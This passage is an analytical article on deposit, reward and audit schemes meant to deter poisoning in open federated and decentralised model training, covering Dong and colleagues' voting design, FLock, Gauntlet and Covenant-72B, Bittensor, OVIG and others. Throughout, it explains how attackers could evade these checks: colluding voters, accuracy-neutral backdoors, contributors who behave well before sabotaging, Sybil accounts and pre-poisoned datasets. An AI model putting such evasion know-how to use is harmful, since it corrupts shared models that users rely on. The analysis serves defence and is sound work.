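The blockchain replaces the central server. It stores and combines the updates, while a smart contract handles the deposits. Each participant splits its data into a training set and a test set, and shares neither.

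1. The system picks some participants at random as proposers and others as voters. Each puts down a fixed deposit. Anyone who can't afford it loses access permanently.
2. The proposers train the current model on their own data and upload the results. The blockchain combines these by ordinary federated averaging.
3. Each voter downloads the averaged model, measures how well it does on the voter's private test data, and votes for or against it.
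4. If more than half vote in favour, the averaged model becomes the shared model. Otherwise the system discards it and keeps the previous one.
5. The smart contract returns or redistributes the deposits.

A voter accepts the new model if:

sₜ ≥ (1 − ε) · sₜ₋₁

Here sₜ is the model's score in this round, sₜ₋₁ is its score in the previous round, and ε is the tolerance, a number between 0 and 1. Some tolerance is necessary because scores fluctuate even when everyone is honest. Dong and colleagues set ε to 0.05, so a voter who measured 0.90 in the previous round accepts any score of at least 0.855. Too small a tolerance made training oscillate and slowed it down, while too large a tolerance left most of the attackers in the system.

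The rule compares each score only with the previous one, so a series of small declines can pass. Five rounds that each lower the score by just under 5% would take it from 0.90 to about 0.70, unless an honest update repaired the damage in between.

The contract settles the votes and the proposals separately. Voters on the losing side forfeit their deposits, and the winners share them equally. If 45 people vote and 15 of them lose, each of the 30 winners gains half a deposit. Proposers get their deposits back if the vote goes in their favour. Otherwise, all their deposits go into a pool for the proposers of the next accepted round. With five proposers and a deposit of 8 tokens each, a rejected round puts 40 tokens into the pool, and the five proposers of the next accepted round gain 8 each.

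No money enters the system from outside, so honest participants can earn money only when someone loses a deposit. A working network would need another source of income to cover participants' computing costs.

### Loan defaults and chest X-rays

Dong and colleagues first simulated the system on records from the lending company Lending Club, training a model to predict whether borrowers would repay their loans. They divided the training data equally among 50 participants, gave each 64 tokens, and made between 10% and 40% of them malicious. In every round, five participants proposed updates and the other 45 voted. The attackers trained on wrong labels but kept their updates close to the previous shared model. The attackers all voted honestly, because the researchers had concluded from a theorem, discussed below, that dishonest voting wouldn't benefit them.

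In a second simulation, the model had to recognise the ten most common diseases in 60,000 chest X-rays. This time the data differed from one participant to the next, as it would between hospitals. The score was AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Malicious participants | Loans, no defence | Loans, votes and deposits | X-rays, no defence | X-rays, votes and deposits |
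|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.963 | 0.965 | 0.677 | 0.683 |
| 20% | 0.946 | 0.969 | 0.640 | 0.688 |
| 30% | 0.801 | 0.952 | 0.594 | 0.676 |
| 40% | 0.709 | 0.955 | 0.483 | 0.673 |

Without attackers, ordinary federated averaging scored 0.975 on the loan data and 0.695 on the X-rays. All figures are averages over five runs. The paper's text reports the loan results as accuracy, which the voters also measured, but a caption labels the matching learning curves as AUROC.

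When 10% of participants were malicious, the defence made almost no difference, because averaging already absorbed most of the damage. At 40%, it prevented about nine tenths of the loss in both tasks. It also made the results more predictable, reducing the standard deviation of the loan model's accuracy across the five runs from 0.266 to 0.021.

The improvement could come from the vote, which discards bad rounds straight away, from the loss of tokens, which gradually removes the attackers, or from both. Dong and colleagues didn't test voting without deposits, so their results can't show how much each contributed. They varied the proposers' deposit from 2 to 32 tokens and found that final accuracy hardly changed, though training took longer to settle when the deposit was small.

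Like the malicious agent in Harris's simulations, these attackers kept going however much they lost, so the deposit only limited how many times they could fail. With 64 tokens and a deposit of 8, a participant who earns nothing in between runs out after eight rejected rounds. A rule that excluded people after eight rejections would have had much the same effect. The deposit would matter more in an open network, where an excluded attacker could return under another name but would have to buy another 64 tokens.

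The vote also missed some attacks. When 10% of participants (five of 50) were malicious, the voters accepted every round until about the 32nd. At least one attacker should have been a proposer in 42% of rounds, or about 13 of the first 31, and these attackers got their deposits back. Averaging one bad update with four good ones probably lowered the score by no more than the 5% tolerance, so the damage was small.

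Both models were small by current standards. An update to the loan model was 587 kilobytes, so one from each of the 50 participants would take up less than 30 megabytes. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out how to combine the updates of large models on a blockchain. Voting also adds work, since 45 participants have to download and test a model that only five helped to train.

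### Why every proposer loses the deposit

The voters test only the average of the five updates, so they can detect a problem with the round from a low score but can't identify which proposer caused it. The contract therefore slashes all five, including those who did their work properly.

This still removes attackers faster than honest participants, because an attacker's presence makes any round worse. Suppose 20 of the 50 participants are malicious. A round with a given honest proposer contains 1.6 attackers on average, while a round with a given attacker contains 2.6, counting that attacker. Attackers are therefore in rejected rounds more often, and their balances fall behind over many rounds. In the simulations, honest proposers gained tokens on average, and most malicious ones eventually ran out.

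Honest participants can fare much worse than the average. In the same example, an honest proposer has an 89% chance of sharing a round with at least one attacker. Not all of these rounds fail, but when one does, the honest proposer loses as much as the attacker. A single attacker who spoils a round loses 8 tokens and costs the four honest proposers a total of 32.

Dong and colleagues found that a larger deposit shortened the time malicious proposers survived, as intended, but could also shorten the time honest proposers survived when a large share of participants was malicious. At the highest deposit of 32 tokens, two rejected rounds use up the starting balance. The honest participants who remain can become quite rich, partly from the deposits of less lucky honest participants, so the average balance may rise even when many participants have been excluded.

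The researchers therefore advise against a very high deposit, even though the deterrence condition in the previous section may require one. Testing each update separately would make it easier to assign blame, but every voter would have to evaluate five models per round instead of one.

### Does dishonest voting pay?

The design depends on the voters, so Dong and colleagues tried to prove that even malicious participants should vote honestly. In their theorem, a share r of the voters is malicious. The honest voters all vote one way, the malicious ones all vote the other way, and each voter has deposited γ.

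If r is below one half, the malicious voters lose the vote and each forfeits γ. If r is above one half, they win and share the deposits of the honest minority, so each gains γ(1 − r)/r. With 60% malicious voters, for example, each gains two thirds of a deposit. The proof then averages the result over all values of r from 0 to 1, with equal weight for each:

expected return = −0.5γ + (ln 2 − 0.5)γ ≈ −0.31γ

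The first term is the average contribution from votes the malicious side loses, and the second is the average contribution from votes it wins. Because the total is negative, the researchers conclude that a malicious voter who keeps voting dishonestly will run out of tokens.

The equal weighting is hard to justify. It makes a group of voters that is 90% malicious as likely as one that is 10% malicious, although the paper elsewhere assumes that attackers make up less than half of all participants. The probability that attackers get a majority of the votes depends on their share of the population and on the number of voters. The next table gives this probability for voters drawn at random from a large population.

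| Malicious share of the population | Dishonest majority among 5 voters | Dishonest majority among 25 voters |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | less than 0.1% |
| 20% | 5.8% | less than 0.1% |
| 30% | 16.3% | 1.7% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 15.4% |

With five voters and a population that is 40% malicious, the chance of a malicious majority is 31.7% (23.0% for exactly three malicious voters, 7.7% for four and 1.0% for five). In those rounds, attackers could push through a poisoned model or reject a good one. They would get their own deposits back and take those of any honest voters.

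An attacker who votes dishonestly in every round would still lose about 0.21 of a deposit per vote in this example, so to that extent the theorem's conclusion holds under a more realistic calculation. But attackers who work together can count how many of their accounts the system has picked, compare that with the total number of voters, and vote dishonestly only when they hold a majority. If the honest voters all agree, attackers using this strategy never lose a deposit and earn an average of 0.27 of a deposit per vote.

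The proof explicitly allows malicious participants to collude, but its calculation of their return assumes they vote without knowing r. It therefore doesn't rule out dishonest voting by a coordinated group, even one that cares only about tokens.

In the researchers' experiments, the malicious participants could never have won a vote by themselves, because there were at most 20 of them among the 50 participants and a majority of the 45 voters was 23. They would have lost every vote in which the honest voters agreed, which is a stronger result than the theorem gives.

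Dong and colleagues ran a separate simulation with honest proposers and dishonest voters. The dishonest voters ran out of tokens within about 40 rounds, even with the smallest deposit of 2 tokens. This is close to the expected figure of about 36 rounds, since a participant with 64 tokens can lose 2 tokens 32 times and votes in nine rounds out of ten. The simulation didn't include the case in which dishonest voting is profitable.

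So the protection in these experiments came mostly from having nearly everyone vote. Even then, the margin was narrow when 40% of participants were attackers. If all 20 attackers were voters and opposed a good update, three mistaken votes among the 25 honest voters would be enough to reject it. Such mistakes are plausible because each voter relies on a small private test set. Having every participant test every update would hardly be practical in a network of thousands, and a smaller group of voters would make a dishonest majority possible again.

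### What the assumptions leave out

Dong and colleagues define malicious behaviour as an action that intentionally lowers the shared model's overall performance. This definition suits the voting rule, since voters measure overall performance. But it leaves out backdoors that don't affect accuracy, so the contract would reward a proposer who planted one.

The researchers also count a malicious participant as honest while it behaves well, reasoning that it does no harm. Yet their proof describes participants who behave well to survive and sabotage the training later. Such a participant collects a share of other people's lost deposits while it waits, so it may have more tokens when it attacks than when it joined. Removing attackers after several rejected rounds works against constant attackers, but it offers much less protection against an attack that needs only one successful round, like that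 of Bagdasaryan and colleagues.

The assumption that attackers are a minority applies to accounts, not people, so an attacker could break it with Sybil identities. To outnumber 50 honest participants, an attacker would need 51 accounts, which would require 3,264 tokens in deposits at 64 tokens each. With most of the accounts, the attacker would usually win votes and could begin to recover the cost from honest voters' deposits.

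Finally, Dong and colleagues assume that everyone is rational and tries to gain as much or lose as little as possible while pursuing their goals. Their calculation of a dishonest voter's return includes only tokens won from or lost to other voters, which sets the outside gain G in the earlier deterrence condition to zero. If G is large enough, an attacker could lose tokens on every vote and still gain overall.

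### What FLock has deployed

FLock.io adapted the design for FL Alliance, its federated learning service. The company also runs AI Arena, where participants deposit tokens and compete to train the best model for a task. It plans to use FL Alliance to improve finished models from AI Arena with participants' private data.

In a white paper dated January 2025, FLock kept the random roles, the vote and the collective penalty, but changed how penalties and rewards are calculated and funded. The contract takes a percentage of a participant's balance instead of a fixed deposit, and excludes anyone whose balance falls below a minimum. At a rate of 20%, for example, a participant with 100 tokens would fall below a minimum of 50 after four penalties. The task also starts with a pool of reward money, to which the contract adds slashed tokens. Honest participants can therefore earn rewards in proportion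 to their stake even when nobody is slashed.

The white paper also makes it easier for a bad update to pass by accepting updates when the vote is tied, whereas the original design rejects them. This hardly matters with 45 voters, but a worked example on the documentation page *FL Nodes* has only two voters in each round. If each vote counts equally, one dishonest voter could get a poisoned update accepted.

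It isn't clear whether each vote counts equally. The white paper describes a simple sum of the votes, while FLock's general documentation, *Introduction to FLock.io*, describes a contract that weights them by stake. With stake weighting, attackers would need more than half of the tokens staked by the voters in a round, regardless of how many accounts they had. The documentation also describes voters committing to their votes first and revealing them later. This prevents them from copying one another's published answers, but attackers can still agree on their votes in private.

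The current penalty rules are close to the original. According to *4. Rewards*, all proposers in a round are slashed if the vote is negative, and voters on the losing side are slashed whichever way the vote goes. Because voters are penalised for disagreeing with the majority, an honest voter whose data gives an unusual result can also lose tokens. Part of the slashed money goes to whoever calls the contract's slashing function, which gives participants a reason to trigger the penalty.

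FLock's documents differ on where slashing applies. The white paper's section on token supply places it in AI Arena, while the later documentation places it in FL Alliance. The documentation's reward rules for AI Arena base pay on participants' stake and the quality of their work, and include no slashing formula. People who lend tokens to AI Arena participants must still accept the risk of losing money to slashing.

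AI Arena runs on Base, a public blockchain, and uses FLock's actual currency. FL Alliance was at an earlier stage. FLock's roadmap scheduled a beta version for the second half of 2025, but in August 2026 FLock still directed participants to a test network, where the currency for transaction fees was free. The documentation also listed user-created federated learning tasks as a feature not yet released. An attacker who loses a deposit on a test network loses little or nothing of value, so a trial there can show whether the contracts work but not whether the penalty deters anyone.

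## The case for paying only for measured improvement

Instead of requiring deposits, a training platform can measure each contribution before using it, pay for those that help, and leave the rest out of the model. Spammers then earn nothing, and a poisoner's material has no effect. Contributors don't need savings to take part, and if the system misjudges an honest contributor, they lose a payment rather than a deposit.

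The deterrence condition from earlier shows what this approach depends on. When detection also keeps the poison out of the model, the condition is p(S + R + G) > G. Without a deposit, S is zero, and poisoning pays less than honest work only if:

G < pR / (1 − p)

With a reward R of 10, the rule deters attackers whose outside gain is below these limits.

| Probability of detection | Limit on the outside gain |
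|---|---|
| 0.99 | 990 |
| 0.9 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.05 | about 0.5 |

An accurate test can therefore replace a large deposit, but an inaccurate test deters almost nobody. If the attacker keeps the gain even when caught, the test can only deter attacks that gain less than pR, which cannot exceed the reward.

### A fixed test for every update

*A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (Commey, Sarpong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simple version. The server keeps a private validation set of 200 correctly labelled examples and measures each participant's loss on it. If the loss is below 2.5, the server pays the participant 10 and includes the update in the average. Otherwise it pays nothing and discards the update. Each participant spends 2 on computing to take part. The mechanism is Bayesian in that the server knows what share of the participants is malicious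 but not which ones.

If an honest update passes with probability h, its sender earns 10h − 2 on average, so honest work is worthwhile when h is above 20%. If a poisoned update almost never passes, its sender loses about 2 per round and is better off staying away. Commey and colleagues conclude that a rational participant will not poison the model, provided poisoning clearly raises the loss on the validation set. Their calculation counts only the payment and the computing cost, not any outside gain.

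They tested the rule on the MNIST digits with 100 participants over 40 rounds of training, and compared it with plain averaging and with Krum, a rule that keeps only the update most similar to its neighbours. The attackers relabelled every digit as the next one up.

| Malicious participants | Plain averaging | Krum | Payment rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95.3% | 85.3% | 97.0% |
| 40% | 87.1% | 87.2% | 97.0% |
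| 50% | 43.5% | 81.6% | 96.7% |

With half the participants malicious, the payment rule was 53.2 percentage points more accurate than plain averaging. The paper's abstract gives the difference as 51.7 points, which seems to be a mix-up with the 51.75 points of accuracy that plain averaging lost as the share of attackers rose from 30% to 50%. On FashionMNIST, a harder set of clothing pictures, the payment rule reached 80.7% and plain averaging 35.4%, also with half the participants malicious.

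The simulated attackers sent wrong labels in every round no matter how much they lost, so the filter produced these results, not the payments. The filter's task was also easy, because even a model that has learned nothing would pass the threshold of 2.5. By the usual measure of loss, a model that gives each of the ten digits a 10% chance scores about 2.30. The attackers' models failed because they were confidently wrong. Commey and colleagues leave backdoors to future work, and an update that adds a backdoor without raising the loss would earn the full payment of 10.

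The rule also pays for updates that are good enough, even if they don't improve the model. A participant could collect 10 by sending the server's model back unchanged, without doing any computing, while honest participants keep only 8 after costs.

The results do illustrate one advantage over deposits, which is that honest participants lose less when the server wrongly rejects their updates. In the test with 50% attackers, honest participants earned an average of 7.79 per round, which implies that the server wrongly rejected about 2% of their updates. Each mistake cost them one payment. If each had also cost them a deposit of 100, they would have lost about a quarter of their earnings. The paper's accounting is doubtful, though, because its total of about 31,200 matches a payment of 7.79 to all 100 participants in all 40 rounds, when only 50 of them were honest.

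### How Gauntlet scores contributors

Gauntlet, the scoring system behind the Covenant-72B run, measures how much each update changes the model. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes its design for runs that anyone can join. Gauntlet works on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays tokens for AI work.

1. Each contributor receives its own portion of the training data, trains on it, and uploads the resulting change to the model before a deadline.
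2. The validator picks a few contributors at random. It applies each one's change to a copy of the model and measures the loss before and after on random training data.
3. It repeats the measurement on the data assigned to that contributor.
4. It ranks the contributors it has just tested and adjusts their long-term ratings.
5. It runs quick checks on a larger group, including everyone whose updates are currently going into the model.
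6. It turns the ratings into payments and selects the contributors with the highest scores, 15 in the first run. Only their changes enter the model, with equal weight.

The loss score in step 2 is:

loss score = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

Here θ is the model's current parameters, Δ the submitted change, L the loss, and β a scaling factor. If the loss drops from 3.000 to 2.998, the score is +0.002, and if it rises to 3.001, the score is −0.001. The validator sets β below the normal size of a training step because a single contributor's change is noisy and a full step could make a useful change look harmful.

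Step 3 guards against copied work, including the same change uploaded from several accounts. A model normally improves more on the text it has just trained on than on other text. So the validator keeps a running average, μ, which moves towards +1 when a change helps more on the assigned data and towards −1 when it helps more on random data. If a contributor ignores the assigned data, the two outcomes are about equally likely and μ stays near zero. The contributor's score is μ multiplied by the long-term rating, so even a highly rated contributor scores low when μ is near zero.

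The ratings depend on rank because the raw loss scores vary from round to round, even when a contributor does nothing differently. Within a round, however, Lidin and colleagues found that contributors who had processed more data tended to rank higher. They therefore treat each round as a match between the contributors tested in it and use OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games.

The quick checks test whether an upload arrived on time, had the right format, and came from a copy of the model in sync with the validator's. Each failure cuts μ by a quarter, so three in a row leave it at 42% of its earlier value.

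The validator subtracts the lowest score from everyone's, then pays contributors in proportion to the square of what remains. If four contributors then have 0, 1, 2 and 3 points, their squares are 0, 1, 4 and 9, and they receive 0%, 7%, 29% and 64% of the money. Lidin and colleagues chose this rule so that someone with ten processors would use them all for one account, since ten accounts with a tenth of the score each would together earn only about a tenth as much. The rule discourages people who want the money from creating Sybil identities, but an attacker may still prefer several accounts, because each place among the top 15 brings a fifteenth of the influence over the next update.

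### The first open run and its two gaps

Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a 1.2-billion-parameter language model over 20,000 rounds, paying contributors in tokens with real value. They compared it with a model they trained centrally on about 120 billion tokens of text. The open run processed between 100 and 200 billion, since nobody controlled how much work each contributor did. The two models scored nearly the same on three standard tests: 51.0% each on HellaSwag, 71.4% against 71.9% on PIQA, and 59.2% against 58.9% on ARC-Easy.

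In the first half of the run, the open model improved faster than the central one. Lidin and colleagues take this as a sign that contributors processed more data than the standard script required, or tuned their settings, to earn more. A deposit can't produce that effect, because people who only want their money back have no reason to do more than the minimum.

The researchers also simulated the rating system with three contributors. One followed the standard script, one processed twice as much data, and one had fallen three rounds behind. The ratings soon separated them, but none of the three was trying to poison the model.

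Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the score may fail to detect malicious behaviour at all, and that a contributor may send one damaging update before their score drops. The validators could fully test only five contributors per round. If 25 were active, a contributor who earned a place at the top and then turned malicious would have about a 51% chance of going three rounds without a full test. The quick checks would not help, since they don't measure whether a change improves the model. The attacker would also have been paid for the honest work that earned the place, so they may have spent little or nothing to get there.

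The system scales all submissions to the same size before averaging them, which limits the damage from any single update. It then uses only the direction of the combined change to each parameter. Lidin and colleagues report that the scaling greatly reduced the effect of faulty and hostile contributors, though they give no figures. Scaling doesn't stop an attacker from making repeated small changes, and losing future payments does little to deter one who has already achieved their goal.

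### Covenant-72B

In Covenant-72B, published in March 2026, Lidin and colleagues applied Gauntlet to a model 60 times larger. They compared the resulting model with two models of similar size trained in data centres: K2, from the open-source project LLM360, and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, from 2023.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text, in tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
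| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |

Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven tests compared and LLaMA-2-70B on two. Its lead on MMLU came from a short final phase of pretraining on better-quality text, which raised its score from 62.5% to 67.1%. Even so, strangers on the internet had produced a model about as good as one that a large company trained three years earlier with nearly twice as much text. Supporters of open training can fairly say that the project did this without deposits from contributors, since neither paper describes any.

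Lidin and colleagues report tests of the model's ability and some sample answers, but no search for hidden behaviour, so we don't know whether the model has backdoors. Good benchmark results are no evidence that it has none, as the poisoned models of Hu and colleagues showed. On average, about seven of the 24 active contributors were left out in each round, but that number doesn't measure attacks, because the organisers deliberately kept more contributors active than they needed so that a replacement was ready when someone dropped out.

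The organisers prepared the training data, but they could not see what each contributor trained on. Gauntlet allows extra data, because it only checks that a change improves the model more on the assigned text than on random text. Under the standard settings, one contributor processed about 11.8 million tokens per round. The 250 documents that produced a gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments totalled roughly 0.4 million tokens, less than 4% of that. A single contributor therefore handled enough text to attempt such an attack, though it might not work, since averaging and heavy compression would weaken it.

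Soon afterwards, on 9 April 2026, Covenant AI, the company behind the run, announced that it was leaving Bittensor. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, said that Bittensor's governance contradicted its promise of decentralisation. The company accused Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor and co-author of the first Gauntlet paper, of suspending payments to its projects and using token sales to pressure it. Steeves replied the next day that he has no power to suspend payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

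TAO, Bittensor's currency, fell 15% after the announcement, then partly recovered. Whoever is right about the payments, the dispute exposed a weakness of relying on rewards alone. The prospect of future pay keeps contributors honest only while they expect it to arrive and to be worth something.

### Tracing damage when each contributor holds part of the model

Gauntlet can test contributors separately because each one submits a change to the whole model. That doesn't work when each contributor holds only a few layers, as in Agora, because nobody can measure the loss until the text has passed through every layer. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, from the company Macrocosmos, proposes a three-step method called CLASP for tracing poor results to individual contributors.

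1. A coordinating program sends each piece of training text along a random route, through one contributor per layer.
2. It records the route and the final loss.
3. For each contributor, validators average the loss over all the text that passed through them, and flag anyone whose average is unusually high.

Suppose a model has five layers with five contributors each, the normal loss is 4.5, and one attacker raises the loss by 10% on text routed through them. The attacker's average loss is then 4.95. Honest contributors in other layers share a fifth of their routes with the attacker, so they average 4.59. Those in the attacker's layer share no routes with the attacker, so they stay at 4.50. The attacker therefore has a clearly higher loss than anyone else, and the honest contributors in the same layer have a slightly lower loss than those in other layers.

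The Macrocosmos researchers tested CLASP on a toy model with this layout. They drew random losses with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and raised both figures by 10% whenever a route included an attacker. The attackers were easy to identify, but the researchers did not train a neural network and chose the size of the damage themselves, so the test only confirms that averaging can reveal a difference this large. A backdoor might not raise the loss at all, and if an attacker raised it by 0.1%, about 18,000 pieces of text would have to pass through that contributor to distinguish the effect reliably from chance.

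CLASP also assumes that the reported losses are accurate and that contributors in different layers don't work together. Spot checks could help verify the losses. The second assumption is harder to defend in an open network, where one person can hold accounts in several layers.

Macrocosmos left CLASP out of IOTA's first release. Instead, a validator secretly follows a randomly chosen contributor, repeats part of their calculations, and compares the results. Contributors earn a fixed amount for each batch they process correctly, so unlike Gauntlet, this scheme gives them no reason to find better ways to train.

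### What contributors and validators risk on Bittensor

Bittensor consists of separate markets called subnets, each paying for one kind of work. Contributors, called miners, pay a fee to register on a subnet, and under the default rules they never get it back. According to Bittensor's *Registration burn*, a contributor who has paid "has nothing left at stake".

The fee rises by 26% with each registration and halves about every 72 minutes. By default it can't go below 0.0005 TAO, about 15 US cents at the price in April 2026, or above 100 TAO. The 26% rise makes it expensive to open many accounts at once. Starting from a fee of 1 TAO, ten registrations in a row cost about 35 TAO. But if nobody else is registering, an attacker who registers one account every 24 minutes pays about 1 TAO for each and has all ten in less than four hours.

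A contributor with poor scores can also lose their place. Bittensor's *Mining* gives a default limit of 256 places per subnet. When a subnet is full, each newcomer replaces the participant who earns the least, though recent arrivals have some protection. Anyone replaced loses future income and has to pay the fee again to return.

Bittensor now also offers an optional deposit, which is off by default. According to Bittensor's *Registration collateral*, the owner of a subnet can have up to 95% of the registration fee locked instead of spent. Contributors recover the locked part only by earning rewards, at a rate the owner sets. Validators, not the blockchain, judge whether a contributor is cheating. If they decide that one is, they stop scoring that contributor, the rewards end, and the rest of the deposit stays locked.

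Freezing is milder than slashing in some ways. Validators can reverse a mistake by scoring the contributor again, and nobody receives the frozen money, so nobody can profit from a false accusation. Contributors also get the deposit back if the subnet closes, according to Taostats' *Miner collateral*.

Bittensor illustrates the deposit with a trader whose strategy earns excellent scores for months and then collapses, which resembles poisoning discovered late. The trader pays a fee of 10 TAO and earns 80 before validators notice. If none of the fee is refundable, the trader makes a profit of 70. With the deposit, the subnet locks 9 of the 10 TAO and releases 0.2 for every 1 the trader earns. The trader would recover all 9 after earning 45 and end up with a profit of 79, although Bittensor presents the deposit as a deterrent.

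Locking part of a fee never makes cheating more expensive than charging the same total outright, but it lets a subnet charge more without driving honest people away. With a fee of 100 TAO, 95 of it locked, the same trader would recover 16 of the locked TAO and lose 4 overall. An honest contributor would pay 5 for good and get the other 95 back after earning 475. Poisoned work that scores well would release the deposit just as honest work does.

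Validators must also hold stake, either their own or other people's, before they can score contributors, according to Bittensor's *Validating*. They earn more when their scores agree with those of other validators, according to Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*. Lui and Sun (2025) explain that, for each contributor, the blockchain takes the median of the validators' scores, weighted by stake, and cuts unusually high scores. If a validator with 10% of the stake gives an accomplice 0.9 and all the others give 0.1, the accomplice is paid as if everyone had given 0.1. The method is meant to withstand collusion by validators with up to half of the stake.

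The first Gauntlet paper describes validators' stake as tokens "placed at risk" and mentions penalties for dishonest behaviour. Bittensor's own rules penalise validators by reducing their income, but do not take their stake. Learn Bittensor's *staking and delegation* states that stake has no lock-up period, so a dishonest validator could withdraw it before anyone discovered the problem. Validators do risk a fall in the value of their tokens, but this affects both honest and dishonest validators.

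The median also protects only the payments. In the first Gauntlet run, the validator with the most stake published the list of 15 contributors whose changes entered the model. Other validators could reduce an attacker's pay but couldn't remove the attacker from that list.

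## The case for technical checks and vetted contributors

Deposits and rewards depend on someone's judgement of whether a contribution is good. That judgement can be wrong, and an attacker may be able to influence it. Some researchers therefore want security to rest on things participants can check, with money as a supplement at most. One approach confiscates deposits only for faults that others can prove. Another filters out suspicious updates or limits their effect, without fining anyone. Organisers can also restrict a training run to contributors they know.

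### Slashing only for provable faults

Ethereum can slash automatically because two conflicting messages signed by the same validator prove a violation. The nearest equivalent in training is when a participant runs a different computation from the one they agreed to run. Anyone with the same starting model, data and settings can check for this by repeating the work and comparing the results.

Repeating all of the work would double the computation, so designers use three techniques to check only part of it. A commitment is a published hash that fixes a result before its author knows which parts others will check. For large files, this is usually a Merkle root, a single hash calculated from the hashes of many pieces. The author can later reveal one piece and prove that it belonged to the original. In random re-computation, checkers repeat a few randomly selected parts of the work, chosen after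 the commitment. A challenge period is a delay before the result becomes final, during which others can check it and object.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines commitments and random re-computation with a deposit. In its setting, a company that owns a model pays an outside provider to fine-tune it.

1. The owner publishes the starting model, the dataset, the order of the examples and every other setting needed to repeat the training.
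2. The provider trains the model and saves its state at regular intervals, such as every 2,000 steps.
3. The provider publishes commitments to the saved states and the final model.
4. A public source of randomness selects some of the intervals. Each committee member loads the state from the start of a selected interval, repeats the training up to its end, and compares the result with the provider's.
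5. If most of the committee accepts every selected interval, the provider gets the payment and the deposit back. If any interval fails, the provider loses the payment and some or all of the deposit, which also has to cover the committee's fee.

Two honest runs rarely match exactly, because different processors add numbers in different orders and so round them differently. Su and colleagues measured these differences on ten kinds of processor and set the tolerance at three times what they observed. They compare gradients, which indicate how each parameter should change, because manipulation is easier to see there than in the parameters. When they reused a tolerance for other datasets, settings and processors, the check wrongly rejected at most 1.1% of honest intervals.

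They then simulated providers who skipped a tenth of each batch of data, reused old updates, calculated with less precision than agreed, or altered the input. The check caught every instance on all four models. In a subtler attack, the provider added a small push towards chosen wrong answers at each step. Without any check, this changed 86 of 100 borderline answers by a 4-billion-parameter language model. When the attacker had to keep the push small enough to pass the check, none of the answers changed. A longer run changed all ten answers the attacker had chosen but moved the model's overall accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points, so benchmarks would not have revealed the manipulation.

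These detection rates apply only to intervals that the committee repeats. A run of a million steps has 500 intervals of 2,000 steps, and a 5% audit covers 25 of them. A provider who cheats in one interval has a 95% chance of escaping the audit, and one who cheats in ten has about a 60% chance. Brief cheating can be enough, since the attacker in the longer run needed to manipulate only 100 of 10,000 steps to change each answer.

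The deposit has to make up for the intervals that nobody checks. Let p be the chance of catching a cheat, η the chance of wrongly rejecting an honest provider, R the payment, and L the part of the deposit at risk. C is what the provider saves by skipping work, and V is any private benefit from a manipulated model. Honest work pays better if:

(p − η)(R + L) > C + (1 − p)V

If C and η are zero, this reduces to the earlier deterrence condition for the case where detection also prevents the gain. The table shows how the deposit that Su and colleagues require changes with the share of intervals audited, for a run of a million steps and a committee of five.

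| Share of intervals audited | Extra computation | Required deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1% | $2,436 |
| 5% | 14.3% | $493 |
| 10% | 28.4% | $256 |
| 15% | 42.4% | $181 |

Each deposit is close to $24 divided by the share audited, plus the committee's costs. That is large enough to deter a provider who stands to gain about $24 by cheating, which is a plausible amount for someone trying to save on computing. Deterring an attacker with a much larger outside gain still requires as large a deposit as before, because re-computation makes a guilty verdict far more reliable but doesn't reduce the attacker's gain.

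### Two other designs

*PoGO* (Orlicki, 2025) proposes a blockchain whose participants train models. The system picks a participant at random, favouring those with larger stakes. That participant trains a model until its loss has fallen by an agreed amount, then commits to the full model and a compressed copy. A challenge period follows, which might last 20 one-hour blocks. Other participants test the compressed copy on a small sample of data, and halfway through, the trainer must reveal one randomly chosen piece of the full model, which has to match the copy. The update becomes final if holders of at least two thirds of the stake approve it. Otherwise the trainer loses an unspecified fraction of their stake.

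The checks require little computation. Orlicki estimates that if running the data through the model during training takes 10 hours of processor time, the equivalent test takes 45 seconds. But a model the size of GPT-3 would have about 70,000 pieces, and Orlicki concedes that checking one is unlikely to expose a forger who has altered only a few parameters. PoGO can also penalise a trainer without proof of a fault. Because the trainer needs approval from two thirds of the stake, holders of slightly more than one third could make an honest trainer lose money by staying silent.

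Onobhayedo and Oamen (2025), in *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale*, describe a network for 10,000 or more phones and similar devices, which they have designed but not built. A committee adds up masked updates without seeing any individual one, and has to publish a proof that it calculated the total correctly. The design sets three penalties:

- 30% of the stake for an invalid proof
- 20% for favouring certain contributors when repairing the total after devices drop out
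- 10% for failing to complete a round

All three apply to the committee. The people who send updates also put down a stake of at least $10 to $50 per identity, but mainly to make Sybil identities expensive. The masking hides individual updates, so the committee can't trace a harmful one to its sender and instead tests the combined model for toxic language, leaked personal information and unfair treatment of different groups. If the model fails, customers get their money back and no contributor is paid. Operators also have to announce new rules at least five rounds before they take effect, so they can't invent an offence after seeing the results.

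### Correct computation on poisoned data

None of these checks establishes that the training data is clean. Suppose training on clean data would change one of a model's parameters from 0.500 to 0.512, but adding some poisoned examples would make the result 0.509. If a contributor declares the clean dataset and secretly adds the poison during training, a committee that repeats the work gets 0.512 and discovers the mismatch. If the contributor submits a dataset that already contains the poison, the committee also gets 0.509, so the contributor is paid and gets the deposit back. The commitment proves only that nobody has changed the data since the contributor submitted it, which may help to identify the culprit later.

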